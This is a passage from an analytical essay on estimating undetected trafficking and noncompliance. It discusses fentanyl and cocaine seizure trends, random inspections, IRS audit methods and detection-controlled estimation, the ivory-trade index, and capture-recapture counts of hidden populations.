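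Magliocca and colleagues conclude that trafficking is so widespread because of interdiction. The model supports part of this claim by showing that simple rules for balancing profit and risk can produce displacement much like what happened. But the total amount of cocaine entering the simulated network comes from the database and rises over time whatever the interdiction force does, so the model can't show whether interdiction deters anyone from shipping cocaine. The database is also most complete where agencies concentrate their patrols, so some of the movement the model reproduces could reflect shifts in patrols rather than in trafficking.

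### US fentanyl after 2023

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that traffickers in Mexico make from imported precursor chemicals. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) seized 18.8 percent less of it at the Mexican and Canadian borders in the fiscal year ending in September 2024 than in the year before, according to FreightWaves' *Border seizures of fentanyl, drug central to tariff war, fell*. The Washington Examiner's *Why far less fentanyl is being seized at the border* reports that CBP's seizures then fell from nearly 22,000 pounds (10 tonnes) in 2024 to 12,000 pounds in 2025. Officials, politicians and researchers have offered at least five explanations.

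The best evidence that less fentanyl was available comes from outside the seizure totals. Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption hit the trade in 2023, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. Petrova (2026) reports in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* that they found the average purity of seized fentanyl powder peaked at about 25 percent in early 2023 and fell to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Deaths from synthetic opioids, most of them involving fentanyl, reached 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024.

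Users also noticed the shortage. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted threads on Reddit's fentanyl forum that contained the word "drought". They found it in 18 of 13,682 threads from January 2020 to June 2023 and in 143 of 3,993 from July 2023 to October 2024, about 27 times as often. The true increase may have been larger, since moderators banned posts about shortages for part of that time.

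Better smuggling can't easily explain this combination. If traffickers had only found a way past inspectors, fentanyl should have stayed as strong and as easy to buy as before. Lower demand would explain fewer deaths, but it should also have made the drug cheaper, and Reuter told EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that prices had not fallen.

Wider use of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, is another possible cause of the fall in deaths. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists it among several likely contributors, along with safer patterns of drug use. Both may well have saved many lives, but naloxone can't explain why fentanyl powder became less pure or why users reported a shortage. A change in the mix of samples could also move the average purity, because wholesale seizures are usually purer than street ones. Petrova notes, however, that pills show the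 same trend as powder.

The number of fentanyl seizures reported by forensic laboratories fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, and deaths fell by a similar proportion. If deaths were a fair measure of the amount trafficked, the interception rate would have stayed about the same, and the fall in seizures would reflect a fall in trafficking. That assumption is very uncertain, but the agreement between the two figures counts in favour of a supply shock.

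### What disrupted the supply?

There is more disagreement about what caused the disruption than about whether it happened. Vangelov and colleagues compare the United States with Canada, where traffickers mostly import the chemicals and make fentanyl themselves. Opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, which would be unexpected if raids on Mexican cartels or tighter controls at the US–Mexico border had caused the shortage. Both countries' suppliers depend on chemicals from China, and the researchers think Chinese restrictions on those chemicals are the most plausible cause. The US Drug Enforcement Administration also saw signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to obtain precursors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

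The agreement between President Biden and President Xi to cooperate on drugs may have prolonged the shortage, but it can't have started it. The two leaders agreed in November 2023, but purity had peaked early that year and complaints of drought had begun in July.

Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026), in *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, use shipping records, seizures and overdose deaths to reach a different conclusion. They attribute a substantial part of the fall in deaths to enforcement that destabilised the Mexican cartels, and date its beginning to May 2023. This avoids the problem with the November meeting but does not explain what happened in Canada. Both accounts could be partly right, and the choice between them matters little for our question because trafficking really declined in both.

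Later explanations mostly concern 2025. Todd Bensman, formerly of the Center for Immigration Studies, attributes the fall in fentanyl seizures at the southwest border, from 2,000 pounds in October 2024 to 590 in February 2025, to President Trump's threat of tariffs on Mexico. The threat might explain why the decline accelerated, but not why purity and deaths had already been falling for more than a year. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, says that less fentanyl reaches the border because Mexico now seizes it first, and claims that her government has destroyed 2,400 drug laboratories, according to Expansión Política's *El decomiso de drogas en la frontera México-EU crece 30%* (2026). If she is right, fentanyl has become less likely to reach buyers even though US officers catch less of it.

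### Less searching or better hiding?

US officials may also have looked less hard. Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates cross-border smuggling, moved staff to immigration enforcement. Between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, its hours on fentanyl investigations fell by about 30 percent and its fentanyl seizures by 39 percent, according to an audit by its department's inspector general reported in the Arizona Daily Star's *CBP touts lower migrant crossings; fentanyl seizures drop*. Seizures per hour therefore fell by only about 13 percent. If seizures are proportional to hours worked, the cut in hours accounts for roughly 70 percent of the fall in seizures, measured on a log scale.

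That calculation covers one agency, and investigators may have spent less time on fentanyl partly because there was less of it to investigate. At the border, effort seems to have increased. According to the South Pasadenan, CBP moved hundreds of officers to enforcement as far fewer migrants arrived. Blankley reports in *Southwest Illegal Border Crossing Reach Lowest Level For One Year* that CBP's seizures of all drugs reached a record of nearly one million pounds in the 2026 fiscal year, 63 percent above the recent four-year average.

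Seizures of other drugs can serve as a rough control group. An inspector who opens a car door panel will find methamphetamine as readily as fentanyl, so if inspectors had stopped searching, or smugglers had found a general way to evade them, seizures of other drugs should have fallen too. The comparison is imperfect because a small packet of fentanyl contains far more doses than the same amount of methamphetamine, which makes fentanyl easier to hide.

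Arizona's ports of entry show signs of such hiding. In the 2026 fiscal year, the weight of fentanyl seized there fell by 30 percent while the number of seizures rose by about 10 percent, so the average seizure became about 36 percent lighter. A CBP director told reporters that officers were finding smaller quantities and "deeper concealment", mostly in passenger cars. Traffickers may be splitting loads to lose less in each seizure, as the smugglers in NarcoLogic do when patrols increase, or they may have less to send. The number of cars searched would help separate these explanations, because better hiding should lower finds per search even if just as many loaded cars are crossing.

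Deaths give a rough idea of how much evasion might have occurred. US intelligence agencies put deaths from synthetic opioids at about 38,000 in the year to September 2025, almost 30 percent fewer than before, according to Cuarto Poder's *Caída en flujo de fentanilo en 56 %*. CBP's seizures fell by about 45 percent from 2024 to 2025. If the flow fell in proportion to deaths, the interception rate must have fallen by about 22 percent to explain the rest of the drop in seizures. Naloxone may have reduced deaths without reducing the flow, in which case the interception rate fell further. The intelligence agencies say that traffickers may have changed routes.

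The fall in seizures up to the end of 2024 looks mostly like a real decline in trafficking. For 2025 and 2026, I think a continued decline in trafficking is still the main reason seizures fell, but that less investigation and better concealment made the decline look bigger than it was.

### Antwerp and Rotterdam

Cocaine seizures at Antwerp and Rotterdam, Europe's two largest container ports, fell sharply in 2024, but the wider evidence suggests that trafficking did not decline. UNODC's estimate of potential cocaine production rose by about 400 tonnes that year, while worldwide seizures rose by only about 125 tonnes, so unless the purity of seized cocaine changed a lot, more was left for users. The EU Drugs Agency also describes European cocaine as cheaper and purer than a decade ago, the opposite of what happened to fentanyl.

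A ten-year trend in price and purity can't rule out a shortage in a single year. To rule one out, an analyst would want separate price and purity figures for 2023 and 2024, and wastewater measurements from the cities that the two ports supply. Still, a shortage big enough to explain the fall at the ports would be surprising when production was at a record high.

Displacement is an obvious alternative, and it can reduce seizures across a whole region. Suppose 200 tonnes of cocaine reach Europe, half through two ports where officers catch 20 percent and half through other places where they catch 5 percent. Officers seize 20 tonnes at the ports and 5 elsewhere. Traffickers then move 50 tonnes from the ports to the other places. Seizures fall to 10 tonnes at the ports and rise to 7.5 elsewhere, so the total drops by 30 percent, from 25 tonnes to 17.5, even though 200 tonnes still reach Europe.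 An analyst who expected seizures elsewhere to rise by as much as they fell at the ports would wrongly rule out displacement.

Spain's record cocaine seizure in 2024 is consistent with traffickers moving to other ports, but a single load is weak evidence. Border Force found fewer large loads in Britain in the year to March 2025, so the British figures show no sign of such a move. But traffickers could have avoided Britain too, or found ways of hiding cocaine that work at every port.

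Officers in South America may also have stopped more cocaine before it left for Europe. Less would then have arrived at Antwerp and Rotterdam even if evasion had not improved, and European prices should have risen unless traffickers sent enough extra to replace the losses.

Inspection records could help show why seizures fell. If customs officers scanned as many containers as before, with the same equipment and equally good tips, and found cocaine in fewer of them, then less was arriving or traffickers were hiding it better. More finds per scan at smaller ports would suggest that traffickers had moved shipments there. If finds per scan fell everywhere while cocaine in the cities stayed cheap and plentiful, better concealment would be more likely than a drop in shipments.

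## How can the detection rate be measured instead of assumed?

The number of finds per container opened falls when less contraband arrives, when smugglers hide it better, or when officers pick the wrong containers. Officers can rule out poor selection by picking some containers at random. The US tax agency has audited random samples of tax returns for decades, and economists have used the results to estimate how much the auditors miss. Statisticians studying the ivory trade had only seizure reports, so they looked for other data that would show which countries catch and report a larger share.

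### Random inspection beside targeted inspection

Suppose 100,000 containers reach a port in a month. Customs officers open the 5,000 that look most suspicious and find contraband in 400. They also open 2,000 containers chosen at random from all 100,000 and find contraband in 30, or 1.5 percent. If officers find all the contraband in the containers they open, about 1,500 of the month's containers held contraband. The targeted searches found 400 of them, or 27 percent, so the multiplier is 3.75.

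The targeted inspections alone could not have given this answer. Officers found contraband in 8 percent of the suspicious containers, and applying that rate to the whole port would give an estimate of 8,000 containers with contraband, which is more than five times too high.

With only 30 finds, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 1,000 to 2,100 containers, which puts the share caught by targeting between 19 and 40 percent. Rare violations are much harder to measure. If one container in 10,000 held contraband, officers would have to open 300,000 containers to expect 30 finds. Random customs inspection is therefore better for measuring common violations, such as goods declared under the wrong tariff code, than for measuring cocaine smuggling.

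Officers will also miss some of the contraband in containers they open. Suppose they find it in only 60 percent of the opened containers that hold any. The 30 random finds then imply that 2.5 percent of all containers, or 2,500 that month, held contraband. Officers opened 667 of these through targeting and found contraband in 400, so the detection rate is 16 percent. The 27 percent is the share of those 2,500 containers that officers chose to open. Comparing random with targeted inspections therefore measures how well officers choose containers, not how well they search them, provided they search equally hard in both.

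Smugglers can't avoid random selection by learning what officers find suspicious, but they can bias the sample if they learn what was selected in time to avoid inspection. If smugglers driving trucks turn back when they see that officers have picked them, the sample will contain too few trucks carrying contraband. A customs service can prevent this at a seaport by drawing the sample after the ship has sailed and keeping the result secret until the selected containers are on the dock.

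### The US tax agency's random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) draws its sample after taxpayers have filed their returns, when it is too late for them to change what they reported. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the first study in the current program sampled about 45,000 individual returns for 2001, and annual samples of around 14,000 followed from 2006.

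Not every return has the same chance of selection. The IRS divides returns into groups and draws more heavily from some than from others, then corrects for this with weights:

estimated total = sum of (amount found on a return ÷ that return's chance of selection)

Suppose the IRS audits one in 100 business owners and one in 5,000 employees. An unreported $1,000 on an audited business owner's return then adds $100,000 to the estimate, and the same amount on an audited employee's return adds $5 million. This weighting can make a large difference. In the 1982 data analysed in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991), business owners filed 32 percent of the audited returns before weighting and 11 percent after.

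The audits show that underreporting is common when nobody else reports a taxpayer's income to the IRS. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) uses the random audits for 2014 and 2015 to estimate that 65 percent of sole proprietors underreported their business income, by an average of about $13,500. A violation this frequent is easy to measure with a random sample.

These random audits usually cover more issues on each return than the IRS's ordinary audits, which target risky returns, so they find some income that an ordinary audit of the same return would have missed. An analyst comparing the two has to allow for this difference, because the share of evasion that ordinary audits catch depends on their narrower scope as well as on how well the IRS chooses returns.

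The IRS has since changed how it picks returns. For 2021 it used machine-learning models to draw two samples. The first contained 1,500 returns, and every return had some chance of being selected. The second contained 2,500 of the remaining returns that seemed likely to yield a large change in tax. Like the port example, this combines random and targeted inspection, but the random sample is about a tenth the size of the old annual samples. All else being equal, its sampling error is about three times as large. The IRS hopes that better grouping of returns will offset part of this increase.

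When taxpayers don't answer the audit letter, examiners usually disallow the whole of any earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. In its estimate of unpaid tax, the IRS treats all these credits as wrongly claimed. In a separate estimate of improper payments, it assumes that people who don't answer are about as honest as similar people who do. The audits can't show which assumption is right, because these taxpayers never sent the information needed to check their claims.

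Random audits also miss income that examiners fail to detect. The IRS measured this gap in 1976 by having examiners audit returns without seeing the documents that banks, employers and others send to the agency, then comparing their findings with those documents. For each dollar of unreported income the examiners had found, the documents showed another $2.28. The examiners' detection rate was therefore about 30 percent, which gives a multiplier of 3.28.

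In most cases, the IRS then applied this multiplier to income for which it had no such documents. This is accurate only if examiners find the same share of a plumber's cash earnings as of bank interest. Examiners may look harder for cash, but cash also leaves fewer traces, so the multiplier could be too high or too low.

### One record, two possible histories

Feinstein found a way to estimate, without a second source of information, the violations that inspectors miss. His method, *detection-controlled estimation*, uses one equation for whether someone commits a violation and another for whether an inspector detects it. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein 1990) treats detection as all or nothing, which makes the method easier to understand.

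Let F be the probability that a tax return contains a violation, and G the probability that the examiner detects it if it is there. F plays the part that the flow played in earlier sections, but it is now a probability for one return instead of a tonnage. An examiner records a violation only if the taxpayer committed one and the examiner detected it:

P(violation recorded) = F × G

A clean record can arise in two ways. Either there was no violation, or there was one and the examiner missed it:

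P(clean record) = (1 − F) + F × (1 − G) = 1 − F × G

If 60 percent of returns contain a violation and examiners detect half of those, they record violations on 30 of every 100 returns. Of the 70 returns with clean records, 40 are honest and 30 contain violations the examiners missed. Counting every clean record as honest would therefore put the share of honest taxpayers at 70 percent, when it is actually 40 percent.

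F differs between taxpayers, for example with income and type of work, and G differs between examiners. The likelihood of the whole set of audits is the product of F × G for every return with a recorded violation and 1 − F × G for every clean one. In logarithms:

ln L = sum over recorded violations of ln(F × G) + sum over clean records of ln(1 − F × G)

A computer searches for the effects of income, occupation, examiner and so on that make this sum as large as possible.

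### What differences between inspectors reveal

The overall share of returns with recorded violations determines only the product F × G, which is the same identification problem as in S = p × F. A factor that affects only one of the two probabilities makes it possible to estimate them separately.

The choice of examiner can affect whether a tax violation is detected, but not what taxpayers report, because they file before they know who will audit them. Suppose the IRS assigns returns to two examiners at random, and one records violations on 40 percent of their returns while the other records them on 20 percent. The two groups of taxpayers are equally honest on average, so the first examiner must detect twice the share of violations that the second does.

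A factor that could affect both the probability of evasion and the probability of detection is much less useful. Feinstein (1991) finds that examiners seem to detect a larger share of the evasion on more complicated returns, although he had expected complexity to make detection harder. Examiners may try harder with such returns. Or people with complicated returns may evade more, and the model may therefore overestimate the share that examiners detect. He could not test this second explanation with his data.

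Even with random assignment, the two examiners' results show only that one examiner is twice as good as the other at detecting violations and that at least 40 percent of taxpayers committed a violation. The true figure is 40 percent if the better examiner catches every violation, but 80 percent if the better examiner catches half and the other a quarter.

The method chooses between these answers by assuming a shape for the equations. In a group where nearly everyone evades tax, the share of recorded violators would equal the detection rate. Real data rarely contain such a group, but the usual statistical models assume that the probability of evasion follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 percent. The model extrapolates the top of the curve from the part that is observed. If the true curve has a different shape, the estimated detection rate will be wrong even with a huge sample.

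Feinstein shows that if the probabilities of evasion and detection both follow exponential curves, which don't level off, the data determine only the product of their average levels. He adds that this is the only shape that makes the absolute level formally impossible to identify. That is limited reassurance, because nobody knows the true shape. Comparisons between examiners or between groups of taxpayers are safer than the absolute rates.

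Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, had earlier applied the approach to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Because a missed violation can remain at a reactor, he allowed violations to persist from one inspection to the next. He used the models to rank plants by how likely they were to violate the rules and to study how much detection rates varied between inspectors. He also examined how undetected violations relate to abnormal occurrences, the commission's term for significant safety events. These events offer a possible check on the method, since plants with more inferred violations should later have more abnormal occurrences if those violations are real and matter for safety.

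Plant operators may adapt to their inspectors in a way that taxpayers can't. If a manager learns that a strict inspector is coming and fixes the worst problems beforehand, the inspector records few violations and looks lax in the data. The inspector's identity then affects the violations themselves, so it no longer separates the two equations.

### How much do tax examiners find?

Audits often uncover only part of what a taxpayer hid, so Feinstein's 1991 model allows an examiner to detect any fraction of the evasion on a return. If an examiner finds $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden $1,000 and the examiner found all of it, or the taxpayer may have hidden $2,000 and the examiner found half. The likelihood adds up the probabilities of all such combinations. For a return on which the examiner finds nothing, the likelihood is still 1 − F × G, but G is now the probability of finding any of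 the evasion.

Feinstein fitted the model to 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had audited at least 15 of the returns, enough to estimate a detection rate for each examiner. The average rate was about 50 percent in both years. The multipliers were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90 percent confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

The choice of model adds a lot to this uncertainty. When Feinstein analysed unreported income separately and assumed that examiners catch every overstated deduction, the overall multiplier for 1985 rose from 1.96 to 2.77. Yet when he estimated detection rates for both kinds of evasion, examiners appeared to catch a smaller share of overstated deductions than of unreported income. He found this troubling because deductions leave a paper trail.

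Feinstein's multipliers implied total unpaid tax of $83.7 billion for 1987, within 2 percent of an independent IRS estimate of $84.9 billion that relied mostly on the agency's 1976 study. Because the two methods have different weak points, their agreement makes a gross error in either less likely, but both would miss income that no examiner finds and no document records.

The IRS later adopted detection-controlled estimation in place of the old multiplier. Its version estimates how much noncompliance a hypothetical best examiner would have found. Suppose three examiners with similar returns find averages of $900, $600 and $300 of unreported income per return, or $600 overall. If the best examiner finds everything, the true average is $900 and the multiplier is 1.5. If the best finds only 75 percent, the true average is $1,200 and the multiplier is 2. The best examiners' estimated detection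 rate ranged from about 75 percent to over 90 percent across Feinstein's models.

For each return in the sample, the IRS estimates the probability that the examiner missed some income, and how much unreported income there would be in total if so. It then draws a random number to decide whether to add undetected income to that return. Adding the expected amount to each return instead would give nearly every taxpayer a little hidden income, when most have none and a few have a lot. The agency repeats the draw ten times, calculates the tax due in each version and averages the results.

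This correction raises the estimate of tax lost through individual underreporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The overall multiplier is 1.9, close to Feinstein's. For sole proprietors it is 2.3, which raises their estimated tax gap from $34 billion to $80 billion. For a category made up mainly of income from partnerships and similar businesses it is 4.2, which raises the gap from $6 billion to $25 billion. About three-quarters of the published figure for that category is therefore tax that examiners did not find.

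### When every examiner misses the same thing

The best examiner is a useful benchmark only if that examiner finds nearly everything. The correction relies on differences between examiners, so it adds nothing for an offshore account that all of them overlook. According to GAO, the IRS doubts that even its top examiners consistently detect all noncompliance in complex business structures. Taxpayers who can afford good advice therefore have a strong incentive to put their money in such structures.

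An IRS pilot suggests that this problem arises in practice. Two groups of examiners independently reviewed returns with more than $30 million of positive income and selected issues to investigate. One group normally carries out the random audits, and the other specialises in very wealthy taxpayers. In the initial results, the specialists generally selected different issues from the ordinary examiners. If the ordinary examiners usually miss those issues, the correction would miss them too, however well it measures differences among those examiners. The pilot doesn't yet show how much tax is at stake, because an issue worth investigating may not turn out to involve unpaid tax.

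The estimate can also be too high, because Feinstein's model assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none. An examiner who disallows legitimate expenses would look unusually good at detecting evasion, and the correction would then raise other examiners' findings towards that examiner's inflated figures.

If supervisors give the best examiners the most suspicious returns, or if examiners work harder on returns that look suspicious, part of the apparent difference between examiners comes from the taxpayers. When Feinstein allowed evasion and detection to be correlated in the 1982 data, the range of estimated detection rates for individual examiners narrowed to between 40 and 70 percent.

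Feinstein suggests giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners, whose results would help establish the absolute level of evasion and so other examiners' detection rates. Customs services could go further by hiding known packages in containers and counting how many their officers find. This would overestimate the detection rate if smugglers hide goods better than the testers do. The IRS has less freedom to run such tests because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice to check an examiner's work.

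The correction is harder to apply to smaller samples because it generally requires an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income. In July 2025, the IRS told GAO that it was working with an outside group on a new method for estimating what audits miss and planned to use the method in a publication due in summer 2026. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in fall 2025 was still delayed in 2026 while the agency's chief executive reviewed its data and methods.

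### Comparing countries in the ivory trade

Nobody assigns ivory shipments to countries at random, and a country that reports few seizures may have little trade or weak enforcement. It may also have made seizures without reporting them. The Elephant Trade Information System collects these reports for CITES, the international convention on trade in endangered species, whose members are supposed to report each seizure within 90 days. Underwood, Burn and Milliken (2013), in *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade*, developed a model that corrects the system's records for differences between countries. It starts from a simple relation:

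expected reported seizures = illegal transactions × seizure rate × reporting rate

The seizure rate is the share of transactions that a country's officers stop, and the reporting rate is the share of those seizures that reach the database. The researchers could observe neither, so they tested 14 *proxies*, measurable quantities expected to rise or fall with one of the rates. They kept the four that best explained the data.

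Two measures that help to predict the seizure rate are the World Bank's rule of law score and the previous year's *law enforcement ratio*. This ratio is the share of worldwide seizures involving a country, as the place of seizure or elsewhere on the route, that its own officers made. If they made 30 out of 100, the ratio is 0.3. A country that often appears on the route of shipments caught elsewhere but catches few itself probably lets a lot through.

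The other two proxies help predict the reporting rate. One is the share of required annual reports that a country has sent to CITES since joining. The other is the share of its seizure records that reached the database through an automated system, a reminder or a visit by the database's staff, rather than unprompted, sometimes from a charity. This measure of data collection had the largest effect of the four proxies.

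Adjusting for seizure and reporting rates can reverse the ranking of two countries. In a simplified example, Country A reports 60 seizures, with an estimated seizure rate of 50 percent and a reporting rate of 80 percent. Its reports therefore cover 40 percent of transactions, which gives an estimate of 150 transactions. Country B reports only 6 seizures, but its rates are 20 and 10 percent, so its reports cover 2 percent of transactions and the estimate is 300, twice that of Country A.

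The United States reported many more seizures of small amounts of unworked ivory than Cameroon did. After adjustment, Underwood and colleagues found that the two countries had similar numbers of transactions from 1996 to 1998, and that Cameroon had more from then on.

The proxies can show that one country's rates are higher than another's, but not how high either is. If the true seizure rates in the example were half as large, the totals would double to 300 transactions in country A and 600 in country B, but B would still have twice as many as A and the reported seizures would be the same. The researchers therefore publish an index of the trade, set to 100 in 1998, and say that absolute quantities can't be deduced.

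The model used nearly 12,000 seizures in 68 countries from 1996 to 2011 and smoothed out abrupt changes from year to year. The index of transactions roughly tripled between 1998 and 2011 and more than doubled after 2007. Small items of carved ivory made up over 70 percent of transactions in 2011, and most of the growth in this category came from China. Shipments of at least 100 kilograms of unworked ivory accounted for 82 percent of the weight. The figures for 2010 and 2011 are less certain because some countries had not yet sent complete records.

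The estimated split between small and large shipments is less reliable than the estimated trend. The model gives each country one seizure rate for all kinds of ivory in a given year, so in the model a bracelet in a tourist's suitcase is as likely to be seized as several tonnes of tusks in a container. If officers are actually more likely to seize large shipments, those shipments make up a smaller share of the trade than the index suggests. Also, only 47 percent of records gave a weight, and for some large seizures the weight was a rough guess by officers who had no means of weighing the load.

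The index can't be converted into a number of elephants killed either, because some illegal ivory comes from old stockpiles. Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, dated ivory from four seizures made between 2017 and 2019. Most of it came from recently killed elephants, but in one seizure a large fraction was more than 30 years old.

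The model corrects for differences between countries and for changes that show up in the proxies, but not for a new method of concealment that works everywhere. If traffickers found a way to halve every country's seizure rate, reported seizures would halve, the proxies would stay the same, and the index would fall by half with no change in the trade. Better scanners worldwide could likewise produce a false increase. The rise after 2007 is more credible because other studies found more poaching and shrinking elephant populations in parts of Africa, along with growing consumption in Asia.

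Traffickers can also distort the comparison between countries. The law enforcement ratio depends on investigators identifying the countries a shipment passed through. If false papers hide a transit country's role in shipments seized elsewhere, the few seizures the country made itself become a larger share of all seizures known to involve it. Its enforcement then looks better than it is, and the model underestimates its trade.

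Governments have a reason to influence the results too. The monitoring system's report to CITES used the adjustments to identify countries involved in very large shipments, and CITES then placed nine countries and territories, including China, Thailand, Kenya and Tanzania, under an oversight process. A government that wanted to avoid this oversight could send its annual reports more punctually while still leaving out ivory seizures. The model would then assign it a higher reporting rate and a smaller estimated share of the trade.

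## What do repeat and overlapping detections say about what was never seen?

If police and a charity both look for victims of the same crime and keep finding the same people, they have probably found most of the victims. If they rarely find the same person, many victims are probably unknown to both. *Capture–recapture* uses this reasoning to estimate the size of a hidden population. The name comes from biology, where researchers catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

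Capture–recapture works only if the same member of a population can be detected more than once. Officers keep the cocaine they seize, so it can't be detected again. For this reason, criminologists have mostly used the method to count people.

### Two lists

Suppose the police know of 200 victims and a charity knows of 150, with 30 people on both lists. The police know 30 of the charity's 150 cases, or 20 percent. If the charity is just as likely to find a victim the police know as one they don't, the police should also know 20 percent of all victims. Their 200 cases are then a fifth of the total. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of people on both:

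N = n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different people (200 + 150 − 30), so 680 of the estimated 1,000 victims are on neither. Chance variation in the number of shared cases alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 760 to 1,360 for the total.

The formula underestimates the total when the lists share sources. Suppose the police refer 50 more of their cases to the charity, all new to it. The charity's list grows to 200 and the overlap to 80, so the formula gives 200 × 200 / 80 = 500. The two organisations still know the same 320 people, but the estimated number of unknown victims has dropped from 680 to 180. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) describe the same downward bias in any population whose members become easier to catch after the first time.

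The estimate can also be too low when the organisations have no contact with each other, if some victims are easier to find than others. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 victims have careless captors, and each organisation has a 40 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other 500 have careful captors, and the chance is 10 percent. Each list then contains 250 people, with 85 on both, and the formula gives about 735.

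Some errors push the estimate up. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Multiple Systems Estimation* discusses victims of state violence who may report to a human rights group but avoid government agencies. The overlap is then smaller than chance would produce. Clerks also shrink the overlap when they fail to notice that two records describe the same person. If they missed half of the 30 shared cases in the first example, the estimate would double to 2,000.

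These problems are old. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Adolphe Quetelet later recommended it as a cheaper way to take a census, then dropped it after a critic questioned its assumptions. Modern census offices use it, but they can design their second list. They send interviewers to a sample of areas without regard to who returned a census form, and they make the survey large enough to produce substantial overlap. Researchers who study human rights abuses, by contrast, usually have to take the lists as they find them (*Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, 2019).

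### Repeat arrests on one list

A single list can be enough if it shows how often the authorities caught each person. Let f1 be the number of people they caught once, f2 the number they caught twice and f0 the number they never caught. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound for f0:

f0 ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

If police caught 60 people once and 15 people twice, at least 60² / 30 = 120 others escaped them.

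The bound comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of zero, one, two or more arrests when arrests happen independently at some average rate. If each of N people can expect λ arrests during the period, the expected numbers are:

f0 = N × e^(−λ)

f1 = N × λ × e^(−λ)

f2 = N × λ² × e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring f1 and dividing by 2 × f2 cancels the powers of λ and leaves N × e^(−λ), which is f0. The formula is therefore exact, apart from chance, when everyone faces the same risk of detection. In the example, λ is 0.5.

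The estimate is only a minimum when people's risks of arrest differ. Suppose the population also includes 1,000 careful offenders who average 0.02 arrests each. About 980 of them are never caught, about 20 are caught once, and almost none are caught twice. The estimate rises from 120 to about 208, but about 1,100 people actually escaped arrest. The careful offenders add too few arrests to the record for anyone to estimate their number from it.

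To get an estimate instead of a minimum, an analyst has to assume more about how risks vary. *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen, 2003) does this for illegal gun owners in five Dutch police regions. In 1998 and 1999, police there caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and 5 three times.

The researchers fitted a *truncated* Poisson distribution, which leaves out the zeros because police records don't list people who were never caught. If everyone ran the same risk, the pattern of repeats would imply about 0.06 arrests per gun owner over the two years, or a 6 percent chance of at least one arrest. Each person on the list would then stand for about 17 owners, and the total would be 44,201. Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 48,000 from the same records. The Poisson estimate is below that minimum, which suggests that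 the owners did not all run the same risk.

Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore let the risk of arrest depend on each person's age, sex, police region and criminal history. If someone with a given profile has a 25 percent chance of arrest, each such person on the list represents four people, including three who are not on it. Adding up these numbers for everyone on the list gave 62,722 gun owners, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 43,973 to 81,471.

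The risk may also vary in ways the police files don't capture, in which case the estimate is still too low. The researchers found signs of this for drunk drivers but not for gun owners, so they treat their estimate of 113,771 drunk drivers in 2000 as a minimum.

Arrests can also change behavior. A gun owner may leave the gun at home after an arrest, or spend the following months in prison. Fewer people then appear twice, and the estimate comes out too high. If one arrest halved the risk of another, about half as many people would appear twice, and the estimated number of unseen owners would be about twice the true number. Closer police surveillance after an arrest would make the estimate too low. Van der Heijden and colleagues read arrest reports and interviewed officers, and concluded that changes in police behavior could not matter much, but they had no information on how offenders reacted.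 This leaves a lot of doubt about the gun estimate, which depends on only 77 people the police caught more than once.

### Catching the same migrant twice

The US government has used repeat arrests to estimate how many people cross the border from Mexico without being caught. Border Patrol agents fingerprint the people they apprehend, so they can tell when they catch someone again. Suppose they return everyone they catch to Mexico, and some of these people try again. Then:

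share re-apprehended = apprehension rate × share who try again

If 90 percent of returned migrants try again and agents catch 27 percent of all those returned a second time, the apprehension rate is 0.27 / 0.9, or 30 percent. If only half try again, it is 54 percent.

The difference greatly changes the estimated number of people who get in. Suppose agents make 100,000 apprehensions in a year. An apprehension rate of 30 percent implies about 333,000 attempts, of which 233,000 succeeded. A rate of 54 percent implies about 185,000 attempts, of which 85,000 succeeded. Border Patrol's records are the same in both cases because agents don't see the people who give up.

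The method also assumes that a migrant who has just been caught has the same chance of capture next time as everyone else who crosses. People with bad guides are more likely to be caught the first time and, if they keep the same guides, more likely to be caught again. The calculated apprehension rate will then be too high and the estimated number of successful entries too low. Migrants who learn from their first attempt would produce the opposite error.

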